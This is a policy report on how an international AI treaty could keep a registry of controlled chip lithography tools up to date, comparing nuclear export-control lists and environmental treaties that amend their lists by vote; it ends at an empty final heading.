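# Updating a treaty's list of controlled chipmaking tools as technology changes

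## What a registry of lithography tools would list, and why the list would go out of date

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only a few companies can build the machines that do this for advanced chips. Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would require monitoring these machines. One way to do this is through a registry in which each member state declares its lithography tools, their owners and their locations.

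A registry needs a list of tool classes, the categories of machine that states must declare. Manufacturers keep designing new machines after negotiators write the list, so it goes out of date. Treaties and export-control arrangements with lists of chemicals, nuclear equipment or endangered species have had the same problem since the 1970s, and their record is the best evidence of how a lithography list would go out of date.

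As of December 2026, no AI treaty with such a registry is in force. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its framework convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than chip factories. The convention is not in force either. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it has 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

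The United States and China have only held talks and issued statements of principle. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. The methods for checking compliance vary in maturity and need more research and testing, according to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues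 2026).

### How lithography works, and who makes the machines

A lithography system is essentially a projector. *Lithography principles*, a short guide from ASML, the Dutch company that leads this market, describes how light passes through a blueprint of the pattern, known as a mask or reticle, and optics shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive silicon wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Chipmakers develop the exposed coating, etch away the excess material and repeat the cycle for the next layer. Making a finished chip can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report.

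Two kinds of machine matter most for advanced chips. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanner prints with 193 nm light through a thin layer of water, and an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner uses 13.5 nm light. Factories use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for most of the rest.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and it competes with Nikon of Japan in DUV immersion scanners. ASML (2026) reported sales of 300 new and 27 used lithography systems in 2025, down from 380 and 38 in 2024, and those totals include many simpler machines that an AI treaty could ignore. World sales of the relevant tools are probably a few hundred a year at most, few enough for an inspectorate to record each one by serial number.

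The neighbouring steps in the supply chain are almost as concentrated. Scher and colleagues write that the Taiwanese firm TSMC accounts for around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But they also note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips.

### Why a treaty might count scanners as well as chips

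The case for declaring scanners starts with an argument by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that computing hardware is the easiest input to AI development to place under checkable controls because, unlike data and algorithms, it is physical. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), would track the chips themselves, starting at the factories (fabs) that make them, because that supply chain is narrow and secret data centers may be hard to find. Scanners come one step earlier in the chain, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025) includes limits on access to EUV machines and monitoring for new fabs among the measures for intervening at that stage.

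The argument is stronger because a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with approval under it, and then withdraw. Their draft therefore presumes approval for sales of chips between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment.

Most designers of AI agreements have concentrated on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Most include a registry of chip locations, only two include export controls on fab equipment, and the comparison has no category for a registry of the machines. There is a reasonable case for this focus, since Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plant would have to be too large and complex. They expect this to hold for some years. But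 if developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs would suffice, and tracking the equipment would add more. On this view, a tool registry is mostly a precaution for later years, so how easily its list can be revised matters at least as much as the initial entries. The list could go out of date both as more advanced machines appear and as older machines, once harmless, become sufficient to make chips for dangerous AI.

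### The resolution formula

The natural way to rank scanners is by the smallest feature they can print. ASML gives the standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, or smallest feature size, and λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. k1 represents everything else in the process that sharpens the image, and its physical lower limit is 0.25.

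With k1 at 0.3, a DUV immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 prints features of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nm. An EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 reaches about 12 nm. High-NA EUV, the newer type with an NA of 0.55, reaches about 7 nm. The EUV wavelength is 14 times shorter than the DUV one, but the 0.33 NA scanner prints features only about 3.5 times smaller, because its mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light than a lens working through water.

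| Scanner | k1 = 0.25 | k1 = 0.3 | k1 = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion (193 nm, NA 1.35) | 36 nm | 43 nm | 50 nm |
| EUV (13.5 nm, NA 0.33) | 10 nm | 12 nm | 14 nm |
| High-NA EUV (13.5 nm, NA 0.55) | 6 nm | 7 nm | 9 nm |

Wavelength and NA are properties of the machine, but k1 depends partly on how a chipmaker uses it. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* gives controlling the light that falls on the mask as one way to lower k1, and simulating the printing process on a computer is another. Suppose a treaty covered every scanner with a resolution of 45 nm or finer. The DUV immersion scanner would be on the list at a k1 of 0.3 but off it at 0.35. A treaty that sets a resolution limit therefore has to fix k1 as well, and a value that is realistic at signing may be too high ten years later.

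### Multi-patterning and overlay

Even a well-chosen k1 describes only a single exposure. Chipmakers can get finer features through multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several steps. They split a dense pattern between two masks, printing half of the lines with the first and the other half in the gaps with the second. In the ideal case, two such steps reduce a DUV immersion scanner's 43 nm to about 21 nm, and four steps reduce it to about 11 nm, slightly finer than the single EUV exposure in the table. In some variants, deposition and etching create the extra lines, so part of the gain comes from machines that a lithography list would not include.

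Repeated exposures require more masks and process steps, and create more chances of a defect. ASML, which sells the EUV machines, presents EUV as the solution because one exposure can replace several and yields improve. Its point about cost is fair, but the added cost is a commercial deterrent rather than a physical barrier. A government that wants advanced chips badly enough can pay for the extra steps and wasted wafers.

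Multi-patterning works only if each exposure lands where it should. Overlay is the accuracy, in nanometres, with which a scanner aligns one exposure with another. If lines and the gaps between them are meant to be 21 nm wide, and the second exposure is off by 5 nm, one gap shrinks to 16 nm and the next grows to 26 nm. If the error is large enough, neighbouring lines touch and the chip fails. Engineers combine overlay errors and variations in line width into edge placement error, which is the distance between where an edge should be and where it is.

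Two DUV immersion scanners with the same wavelength and NA have the same calculated resolution, even if only one of them can support four-step patterning. The resolution formula also leaves out speed, which matters for a treaty concerned with how many AI chips a country can make. ASML's EXE:5200B, a high-NA EUV scanner, handles 175 wafers an hour, 60 percent more than the model before it.

### Three ways to write a list entry

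The simplest way to list a tool is by model name, such as "ASML TWINSCAN EXE:5000". Nobody can dispute whether a given machine is an EXE:5000. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, named the warships that its parties had to scrap. That method suited a fixed set of ships already afloat, but it works badly for an industry that keeps releasing new models. ASML shipped the first EXE:5200B in April 2025, and a list with only the older name would have been incomplete from that day. The list would also miss any scanner from a new manufacturer.

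A parameter threshold identifies controlled tools by performance instead of by name. An illustrative threshold would be "any scanner with a resolution of 45 nm or finer, at a k1 of 0.3, and an overlay of 2 nm or better". Such a threshold covers successors to existing tools and newly introduced ones without an amendment, and inspectors can test whether a machine meets it. Its weakness is that a manufacturer can design a machine that falls just short of the limit, and a chipmaker can then make up the difference through better processing.

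A functional definition covers tools by what they are made for or can do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses one when it restricts equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling certain nuclear materials. A lithography version might read "equipment especially designed or prepared to pattern advanced logic chips". Such wording goes out of date slowly because it also covers printing methods that nobody has invented yet, but governments could disagree about which tools it includes. The same production processes make smartphone chips and AI chips, so a definition tied to AI chips could cover nearly every modern scanner or, if a government reads it narrowly, none. A catch-all rule, which covers unlisted items because of their intended use, has a similar problem because a registry has to record a machine before anyone knows what its owner will print.

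Drafters can mix these forms. The equipment list in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts "EUV and future High-NA EUV lithography systems" in its top tier. That entry covers a whole technology, so it still applies when the model or maker changes. But the entry omits DUV immersion scanners, which a determined chipmaker can use to make fairly advanced chips.

### Changing the treaty and changing the annex

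However the list is worded, parties will at some point want to change it, and the procedure depends on where in the treaty the list sits. An amendment to the main text is in effect a new agreement, which states negotiate and then ratify one by one through their parliaments or other domestic procedures. Under the default rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. One member might therefore have to declare high-NA EUV scanners for years while its neighbour did not. The Council of Europe's AI convention gives some idea of the pace, although it is a new treaty and not an amendment. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had a single ratification more than two years later.

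Drafters can avoid this by placing the list in a technical annex, a part of the treaty that can have its own amendment rule. That rule can allow simplified amendment, in which a change to the annex binds the parties without each of them ratifying it. Often the parties adopt the change by vote, and any party can opt out within a fixed period. Other agreements require consensus, so a single objection defeats a change, and the annex can be as hard to amend as the treaty itself.

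Scher and colleagues, whose draft leaves many technical definitions to annexes, argue that an agreement adapts best when few parties have to approve a change. Requiring fewer approvals is surely faster, but a state that signs on those terms accepts duties it cannot yet foresee, and they concede that powerful states will join only if their security and economic interests allow. Letting states opt out of new entries would make signing easier, but the state with the most reason to refuse an entry may well be the one that builds the new scanner.

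Comparing precedents means asking of each who may propose a change to the list, who advises on it, who can block it, and when it binds. If only governments can propose changes, a new machine may stay off the list for as long as the one government that understands it says nothing. An expert body, whether standing or temporary, could spot a gap early, but for lithography it would need figures on overlay and output that manufacturers guard closely. A refusal may stop the change for everyone or only for the state that refuses. The treaty's date for the change may differ from the date in national law, and during that gap, the implementation lag, a manufacturer can ship more machines.

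Scanners already in use complicate any update to the list because they last an unusually long time. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still running, and it plans to support one early-1990s model until at least 2035. Owners resell scanners, and ASML offers upgrades that improve overlay and speed or turn an older system into a better model, so a machine that was not on the list when it was sold may later meet the threshold without being moved. If a new entry applies only to new sales, the registry omits all the machines already in use. If it also covers past sales, governments have to trace machines that may have been resold and upgraded since they left the factory.

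## The nuclear suppliers' lists, from 1971 to regular expert review

Governments that export nuclear equipment have kept shared lists of it for more than fifty years. The lists grew out of Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in March 1970. The article lets members supply certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, the inspections and material accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty does not define this phrase, so a government deciding whether to license a pump or a pressure vessel had little guidance.

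### From a treaty phrase to the Trigger List

In 1971 fifteen supplier states, some of which had not yet joined the treaty, began meeting informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The group, later called the Zangger Committee, wanted to agree on what the phrase meant and on export conditions that kept competition fair. Otherwise, companies whose government read the treaty narrowly could win orders that stricter governments had to refuse. According to the committee's history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the members chose to stay informal and agreed that their decisions would not be legally binding.

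The suppliers reached consensus in 1972 on two memoranda, one about nuclear material and one about equipment. Each supplier then declared, in notes to the others, that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. Most also wrote identical letters to the head of the IAEA, which published the texts in September 1974. The memoranda became known as the Trigger List, because the export of a listed item triggers IAEA safeguards. An annex describes the equipment in detail.

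The committee has revised the list thirteen times since then, not counting a correction of minor errors in 2009. In December 1978 it added plants for making heavy water, which some reactors need. In 1984 it added detail on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, to catch up with a decade of technical development. The largest expansion, in April 1994, added equipment for several other enrichment methods. The most recent revision, in November 2025, clarified that heavy water is controlled only when it is for use in a reactor.

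That is about one revision every four years, though the committee published nothing new between March 2000 and February 2008. Every change required consensus, which today means the agreement of 39 governments, including China, Russia and the United States. The treaty's own wording has not changed, because its functional definition is broad enough to leave alone and a less formal body has supplied the detail.

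### What the lists missed before 1992

In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device after receiving nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven governments, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in London to tighten the conditions of supply. The talks grew to include suppliers outside the NPT and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1978, the group published guidelines with its own Trigger List, which built on the Zangger Committee's work.

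According to the NSG's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group was not active between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines remained in place. Meanwhile, the Zangger Committee revised its list four times between December 1978 and February 1990.

Neither list stopped Iraq, a party to the NPT, from pursuing a secret weapons programme. Iraq sought dual-use items (goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses) that the NSG guidelines did not cover, and used them to build its own Trigger List items. (The NSG's history describes this case without naming the country.) More frequent updates to the Trigger List would not have closed this gap, because a machine tool that any car factory might buy is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work and so fell outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. A lithography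 list that covered only complete scanners would have a similar gap if a state bought lasers, optics and wafer stages separately and assembled its own machine.

A committee at the 1990 NPT review conference urged states to coordinate their controls on relevant items that Article III.2 didn't cover. In 1992 the NSG met in Warsaw and adopted a second set of guidelines with a list of dual-use items. Members also agreed to tell each other when they refused a dual-use export, and to consult the government that had refused it before approving a similar sale themselves.

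The Dual-Use List still covered only what the NSG had thought to include, so in 2004 the group added a catch-all rule. It was meant to give governments a legal basis for controlling unlisted nuclear-related items that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule would suit a registry less well than it suits export licensing, where a government can investigate the buyer and stop a particular sale.

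### Examples on one list, numbers on the other

The NSG's Trigger List is illustrative. It gives examples, with notes to help governments interpret them, but the test is always whether an item is especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. The Dual-Use List is definitive and covers only what it describes, in narrow technical language. According to the IAEA document, it is meant to include only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

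Even an illustrative entry can become outdated, as happened with the one for machines that open spent fuel rods at reprocessing plants, where operators extract plutonium and uranium. The old text focused on guillotine-like blades that chop the rods into pieces. The NSG's replacement text, reproduced in a US rule in the Federal Register (2021), covers equipment that "cuts, chops, shears, or otherwise breaches" the metal cladding and mentions lasers and peeling machines as alternatives. The machine's purpose had not changed, but the old description was too closely tied to one way of achieving it.

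Dual-use entries depend much more on parameter thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, shows how small some adjustments are. In 2012 the NSG lowered the strength at which it controls maraging steel, a very strong alloy, from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals, so the list now covered a steel rated at 2,000 megapascals. The limit for copper vapour lasers fell from 40 to 30 watts of average power.

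A threshold also depends on the test method. The NSG list controlled some machine tools at a positioning accuracy of 6 micrometres, while the American list used 4.5 micrometres for the same tools. The United States had moved to a 2006 edition of the international measuring standard while the NSG still used the 1988 edition, so the Bureau of Industry and Security adjusted its figure to keep the two controls equal in scope. An overlay limit for scanners would also need a named test method, and somebody would have to update the limit when the method changed.

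The 2012 changes also covered upgrades. The NSG lists frequency changers above a certain performance level, which can be used to control the speed of electric motors. It added software and encryption keys specially designed to raise an unlisted unit to that level or to release performance that the manufacturer had locked. This is a useful precedent for controlling the scanner upgrades that ASML sells.

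### The review of 2010 to 2013

Most of these changes came from what the NSG called a fundamental review of both lists. It began the review at its 2010 Plenary, the annual meeting of all members, to keep up with technology. Technical experts from the member governments met regularly for three years, and the review ended at the 2013 Plenary in Prague with 54 agreed amendments. Some amendments added equipment, such as a type of vacuum pump, and others removed it. For example, the NSG dropped general ammonia synthesis units from the Dual-Use List but kept those specially made for heavy water production on the Trigger List.

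The experts also left a gap in the controls on gas centrifuges. They widened the controls to cover rotors, the spinning tubes inside, with internal diameters from 75 mm to 650 mm. But according to a later US rule in the Federal Register (2023), they did not change the matching entries for equipment used to make rotors, including the mandrels that shape the tubes. Those entries still stopped at 400 mm, so for about nine years a 500 mm rotor was on the list but a mandrel for forming it was not. The NSG corrected the mismatch in 2022. The specialists had missed it during three years of work, and a similar mismatch could arise wherever one entry depends on a number in another.

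### How a change is made today

The Prague meeting replaced the one-off review with a standing expert body, the Technical Experts Group, which meets only when the Consultative Group refers a technical question to it. The Consultative Group may ask whether an entry is missing or no longer needed, whether a parameter is obsolete, or whether the lists take proper account of a new technology. The NSG has no formal secretariat, so in practice it relies on a member government to notice a problem and raise it. Companies can contribute through occasional workshops, most recently in April 2024, but their governments choose who attends.

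The experts send their recommendations to the Consultative Group, which meets between Plenaries to discuss the guidelines and the technical annexes. The Plenary makes the final decision, and all 48 members must agree.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) posts agreed changes on its website after each Plenary, as preliminary information, and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years, according to its *Guidelines* page. Each government decides whether to act on the website notice or wait for the IAEA. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at this year's NPT review conference give 21 April 2026 as the date on which the IAEA published the changes from 2023, 2024 and 2025. A government that waited for that text would have started work on the July 2023 changes 33 months after the NSG agreed them. Exporters have to comply only after their government has put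 the changes into national law.

The NSG can also make decisions between Plenaries. In December 2009 it used what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls its "intersessional silent approval procedures" to change an entry on coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of manufactured parts. The change adopted a broader name for the machines and a newer measuring standard, and left the error limit as it was. In diplomacy, silent approval normally means that a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The NSG's published account of how it works does not mention the procedure or give a time limit. If the NSG follows the usual pattern, any member can still block a change, but only by objecting in time, and uncontroversial corrections like the 2009 one need not wait for the next Plenary.

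### How long national law takes

The United States publishes dated rules that cite the NSG decisions they implement, so its delay in implementing them is easy to measure. The table shows the delay from the month of each decision to the Commerce Department's rules of August 2014 and August 2023.

| NSG decision | Example of what changed | In force in US rules | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Clearer wording on five-axis machine tools | August 2014 | 9 years 2 months |
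| December 2009 | New measuring standard for coordinate measuring machines | August 2014 | 4 years 8 months |
| June 2012 | New entry for certain vacuum pumps | August 2014 | 2 years 2 months |
| June 2013 | Last changes from the fundamental review | August 2014 | 1 year 2 months |
| June 2019 | Narrower wording on hydrogen purification systems | August 2023 | 4 years 2 months |
| June 2022 | Wider diameter range for rotor-making equipment | August 2023 | 1 year 2 months |

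The longest delays mattered least, because the 2005 wording on machine tools did not extend the controls and the 2019 text on purification systems ruled out an overly broad reading. The delay on vacuum pumps was more serious, because the corresponding US list had no entry for them for two years after the NSG agreed to control them. The NSG took nine years to notice the error in the rotor-making entries or agree on a correction, which then took more than a year to reach US rules.

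Part of the lag comes from combining several years of decisions into each rule, but even the newest decision in each was 14 months old. The 2023 delay was probably due to drafting and coordination inside the government, or the changes were not urgent enough for a separate rule. Public consultation was not the cause, because the rule was exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and comment, according to the Federal Register notice.

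Other agencies handle Trigger List equipment, which adds another set of rules to revise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) brought its update into force four days after the Commerce Department's. It was slower to adopt the new text on opening fuel rods. The Zangger Committee adopted an equivalent change in February 2020, and the commission's rule followed 17 months later, in July 2021. All these figures describe one country with a large export-control bureaucracy, and other members may be faster or slower.

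### What voluntary guidelines gain and lose

The NSG's guidelines are not legally binding. Members make a political commitment and carry it out through their own laws, so a list change needs no ratification and is far easier to agree. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the NSG's Argentine chair at the NPT review conference in May, reported in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that the group had adopted list changes after its 2023, 2024 and 2025 Plenaries. These changes needed consensus among members that include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and the group reached it during a period of war and bad relations in which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for arms and dual-use goods, fell into deadlock. A more formal arrangement would not necessarily have done better. The IAEA's 1997 model for stronger safeguards agreements copied the Trigger List into an annex, which has not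 kept pace with the list.

But recent changes have been modest. In 2025 the NSG adjusted the temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, and added helium to the entry. In 2024 it finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice and concluded that its special arrangements for enrichment exports needed no change. Members' agreement on such matters is weak evidence that they would accept an addition that hurt one of them commercially. The NSG describes its largest steps, in 1978, 1992 and 2004, as responses to major proliferation crises. The review of 2010 to 2013 is the main sign that it can also make many changes at once for technical reasons.

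The drawback is that members apply the lists unevenly. They adopt changes at different times and interpret the illustrative entries for themselves. They also make their own licensing decisions, because the NSG does not rule on export applications as a group. Nor does membership guarantee equal treatment. China joined in 2004 along with Estonia, Lithuania and Malta. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security updated its rules for newer members in 2014, it removed certain nuclear-related licence requirements for seven of them but kept them for China. In August 2023 the United States added further controls on China, described in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Nuclear Nonproliferation Controls on the People's Republic of China* (2023).

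Export licensing can work despite a good deal of this because each government judges its own sales, but a registry would work less well. If one state began declaring a tool class in 2027 and another in 2030, nobody could compare their totals for the years between, and a missing scanner might mean either a violation or a late change in national law.

States outside the NSG have complained that suppliers meet in confidence and impose conditions on countries that had no part in writing them. Some suspect an effort to deprive them of the benefits of nuclear technology. In the IAEA document, the group's members say they understand the concern but insist that their aim is to meet their duties under the NPT and so make peaceful trade possible. They say confidentiality allows frank discussion and makes consensus easier, and that the group publishes its decisions. They also note that most members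 import much of their own nuclear equipment and have to give suppliers the same assurances as everyone else.

This answers the charge of bad faith better than the charge of exclusion. The group expects candidates for membership to be able to supply listed items, or at least to have them pass through their territory, which excludes many countries that only buy them. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a history by an American non-profit, members agreed in 1993 that an invitation to join requires consensus and that a new member must accept both sets of guidelines in full. Any state can declare that it follows the guidelines without joining, but this gives it no say in later changes to the lists.

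## Environmental treaties that change their lists by vote, 1973 to 2025

Three environmental treaties let members outvote a state that objects to a change in the treaty's list, whereas any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block a change to its lists by refusing to agree. CITES, the 1973 convention on endangered species, regulates international trade in wild animals and plants. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel far from where people use them. The treaties differ on whether an outvoted state has to comply with the change.

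### CITES: a two-thirds vote and 90 days

CITES bars most commercial trade in species listed in Appendix I, which are threatened with extinction, and allows trade under permits in species listed in Appendix II. Under Article XV, reproduced in Lexmea's *CITES Convention* (1973), any party may propose a change to either appendix by sending the text to the secretariat at least 150 days before the next meeting. The secretariat consults the other parties and circulates their responses at least 30 days before the meeting. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, not counting abstentions.

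An amendment to CITES Appendix I or II enters into force 90 days after the meeting that adopts it for every party that has not made a reservation, according to the treaty text quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To Appendices I and II* (1994). A party that makes a reservation within those 90 days counts as a non-member for trade in the species concerned but remains a member for everything else.

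Parties vote often. At their meeting in November and December 2025, they reviewed 50 listing proposals, held 46 rounds of voting and added 77 species, according to the *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. A lost vote can also lead to a compromise. According to the same report, a committee rejected a listing for guggul, a shrub used in medicine and incense, because of concerns about enforcement. Pakistan then offered to exclude finished products ready for retail sale, and the full conference adopted the narrower listing by secret ballot.

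The rule is weaker when several states make the same reservation. Iceland, Japan and Norway have reservations on several whale species, so they can trade whale meat among themselves outside the CITES controls. If two states refused to declare the same class of scanner, they could likewise sell it to each other without the sales appearing in the registry.

### The Montreal Protocol: two routes for two kinds of change

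The Montreal Protocol sets timetables for cutting the production and consumption of listed chemicals. Article 2(9) lets the parties "adjust" these timetables and the figure for how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. The secretariat circulates proposals at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus first and may vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority, according to the text in Pick-upau's *Montreal Protocol*.

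In the original version, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the biggest users extra weight. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, replaced this test with two separate majorities, one among the developing countries that qualify for later deadlines and one among the remaining parties, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other.

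An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party and takes effect six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, circulates it, unless the parties set another date. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes this rule. It has no opt-out, so a state that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the protocol. The parties adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force 251 days later, on 7 March 1991, by the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of the adjustments of December 1995 took 242 days, by the dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

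Adding new chemicals is slower. Article 2(10) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (University of Oslo) requires the parties to use the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only those that ratify it.

Adding chemicals by amendment takes much longer than adding them by adjustment, as the Kigali Amendment shows. It extended the treaty's controls to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties adopted it on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force 808 days later, on 1 January 2019, for the states that had ratified it by then. China accepted it in 2021 and the United States ratified it in 2022, so the new controls did not bind two of the largest producers for several years. If the parties could have added the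 chemicals by adjustment, the limits would probably have bound both countries within a year.

### The Stockholm Convention: expert review and a year to refuse

Any party to the Stockholm Convention can propose a chemical for listing, but the proposal goes first to an expert body, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee. The committee checks whether the chemical meets screening criteria such as persistence and toxicity. It then prepares a risk profile to assess whether the chemical is likely to cause serious harm far from its source, and a risk management evaluation to consider possible controls and alternatives. The committee sends its recommendation to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all members.

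Under Articles 21 and 22 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (Centre for International Law, 2001), the conference must seek consensus on a change to the lists and can adopt it by a three-fourths vote if that fails. Each party then has one year from the depositary's notice to say that it cannot accept the change. According to the Stockholm Convention secretariat, a state can also declare when it joins that changes to the main lists will bind it only once it ratifies them. Most parties have not made this declaration, so a change binds them unless they object within the year.

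### One pesticide, from proposal to obligation

Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers have used in more than 88 countries, went through every stage. In 2021 the European Union decided to propose it for listing (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)47*, 2021). The POPs Review Committee agreed at its seventeenth meeting, in January 2022, that the chemical met the screening criteria (POPs Review Committee, *Chlorpyrifos draft risk profile*). Later that year the committee could not agree that chlorpyrifos was likely to cause significant harm through long-range transport, so it put off the decision until its October 2023 meeting (POPs Review Committee, *Draft risk profile*, 2023). At that meeting it adopted the risk profile and moved on to possible controls (POPs Review Committee, 2024).

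The conference listed chlorpyrifos for elimination in early May 2025, but the UN did not send the formal notice until 16 December. Countries have a year from the date of the notice to opt out, so the listing takes effect on 16 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025). That is more than five years after the proposal and about 590 days after the vote. Paperwork between the decision and the notice caused seven months of the delay. A lithography treaty could avoid this by starting the opt-out year on the day of adoption.

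The parties also weakened the ban before adopting it. The committee had recommended seven exempt uses, but the conference allowed 22, according to the campaign group Pesticide Action and Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025). The final text exempts pest control on 18 named crops, including barley and wheat, and four other uses. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) reported that some delegates complained that exemptions added at the conference bypassed scientific review, while many governments cited food security and a lack of proven alternatives.

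India's pesticide manufacturers led the opposition to the listing, with their government's support, and welcomed the five-year exemptions, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India* (2025). India helped to soften the listing and can still decline to be bound by it, because it is one of the states that must ratify each change before it applies to them.

Even so, the possibility of a vote probably helped. During the same two weeks in Geneva, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention also considered chlorpyrifos. A listing under that treaty requires exporters to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept the chemical, a much lighter duty than elimination. But listing requires consensus, and the parties could not reach it. The comparison is imperfect because the Stockholm parties could offer exemptions and opt-outs, which made it easier for opponents to give way.

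### How often the lists change, and who refuses

All these lists change often by treaty standards. The table shows how many meetings changed each list, with the amendments that added chemicals to the Montreal Protocol on a separate line.

| Type of change | Majority needed | When it binds | Changes so far | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES appendices | Two-thirds | 90 days after the meeting | At all 20 regular meetings, 1976–2025 | Reservation within 90 days |
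| Montreal adjustment | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | 6 months after notice | At 7 meetings, 1990–2018 | None |
| Montreal new chemicals | Two-thirds, then ratification | After enough states ratify (808 days for Kigali) | 4 amendments, 1990–2016 | Not bound until it ratifies |
| Stockholm listing | Three-fourths | 1 year after notice | At 9 successive meetings, 2009–2025 | Opt-out within 1 year, or prior declaration |

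The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the adjustments by meeting. The Stockholm count adds the 2023 and 2025 conferences to those of 2009 to 2022 covered in the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024).

Formal opt-outs from Stockholm listings are rare. The United Nations' official status record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, contains 12 from nine parties between 2010 and 2025. The parties have since withdrawn five of them. Some of the 12 were little more than requests for time. In November 2014, the European Union refused the listing of a flame retardant because its own legislation was not ready, then accepted it 17 months later.

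Six of the 12 opt-outs concern chemicals that the conference listed in 2023, and all six cover UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom were among those that refused the listing. A few months later, the conference acted on a proposal from Ethiopia, which had also opted out, and reopened the entry to exempt certain uses in aircraft. It had never reopened a listing this way before, and many delegates insisted that this must not become a precedent. In this case, the refusals seem to have served as a warning that the original entry was too broad.

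The number of opt-outs understates how many states stay outside a listing, because 18 of the 186 parties, including China, India, Russia and South Korea, have declared that a change binds them only if they ratify it. The changes of 2009 took effect for most parties in August 2010, but China ratified them only in December 2013. Russia accepted some of them in 2016, and India accepted some in 2020. In 2015 the conference voted to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's objection. In 2020 India accepted one of the other listings from that meeting but not pentachlorophenol, so the vote did not change India's obligations.

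### Is a new scanner a tighter entry or a new one?

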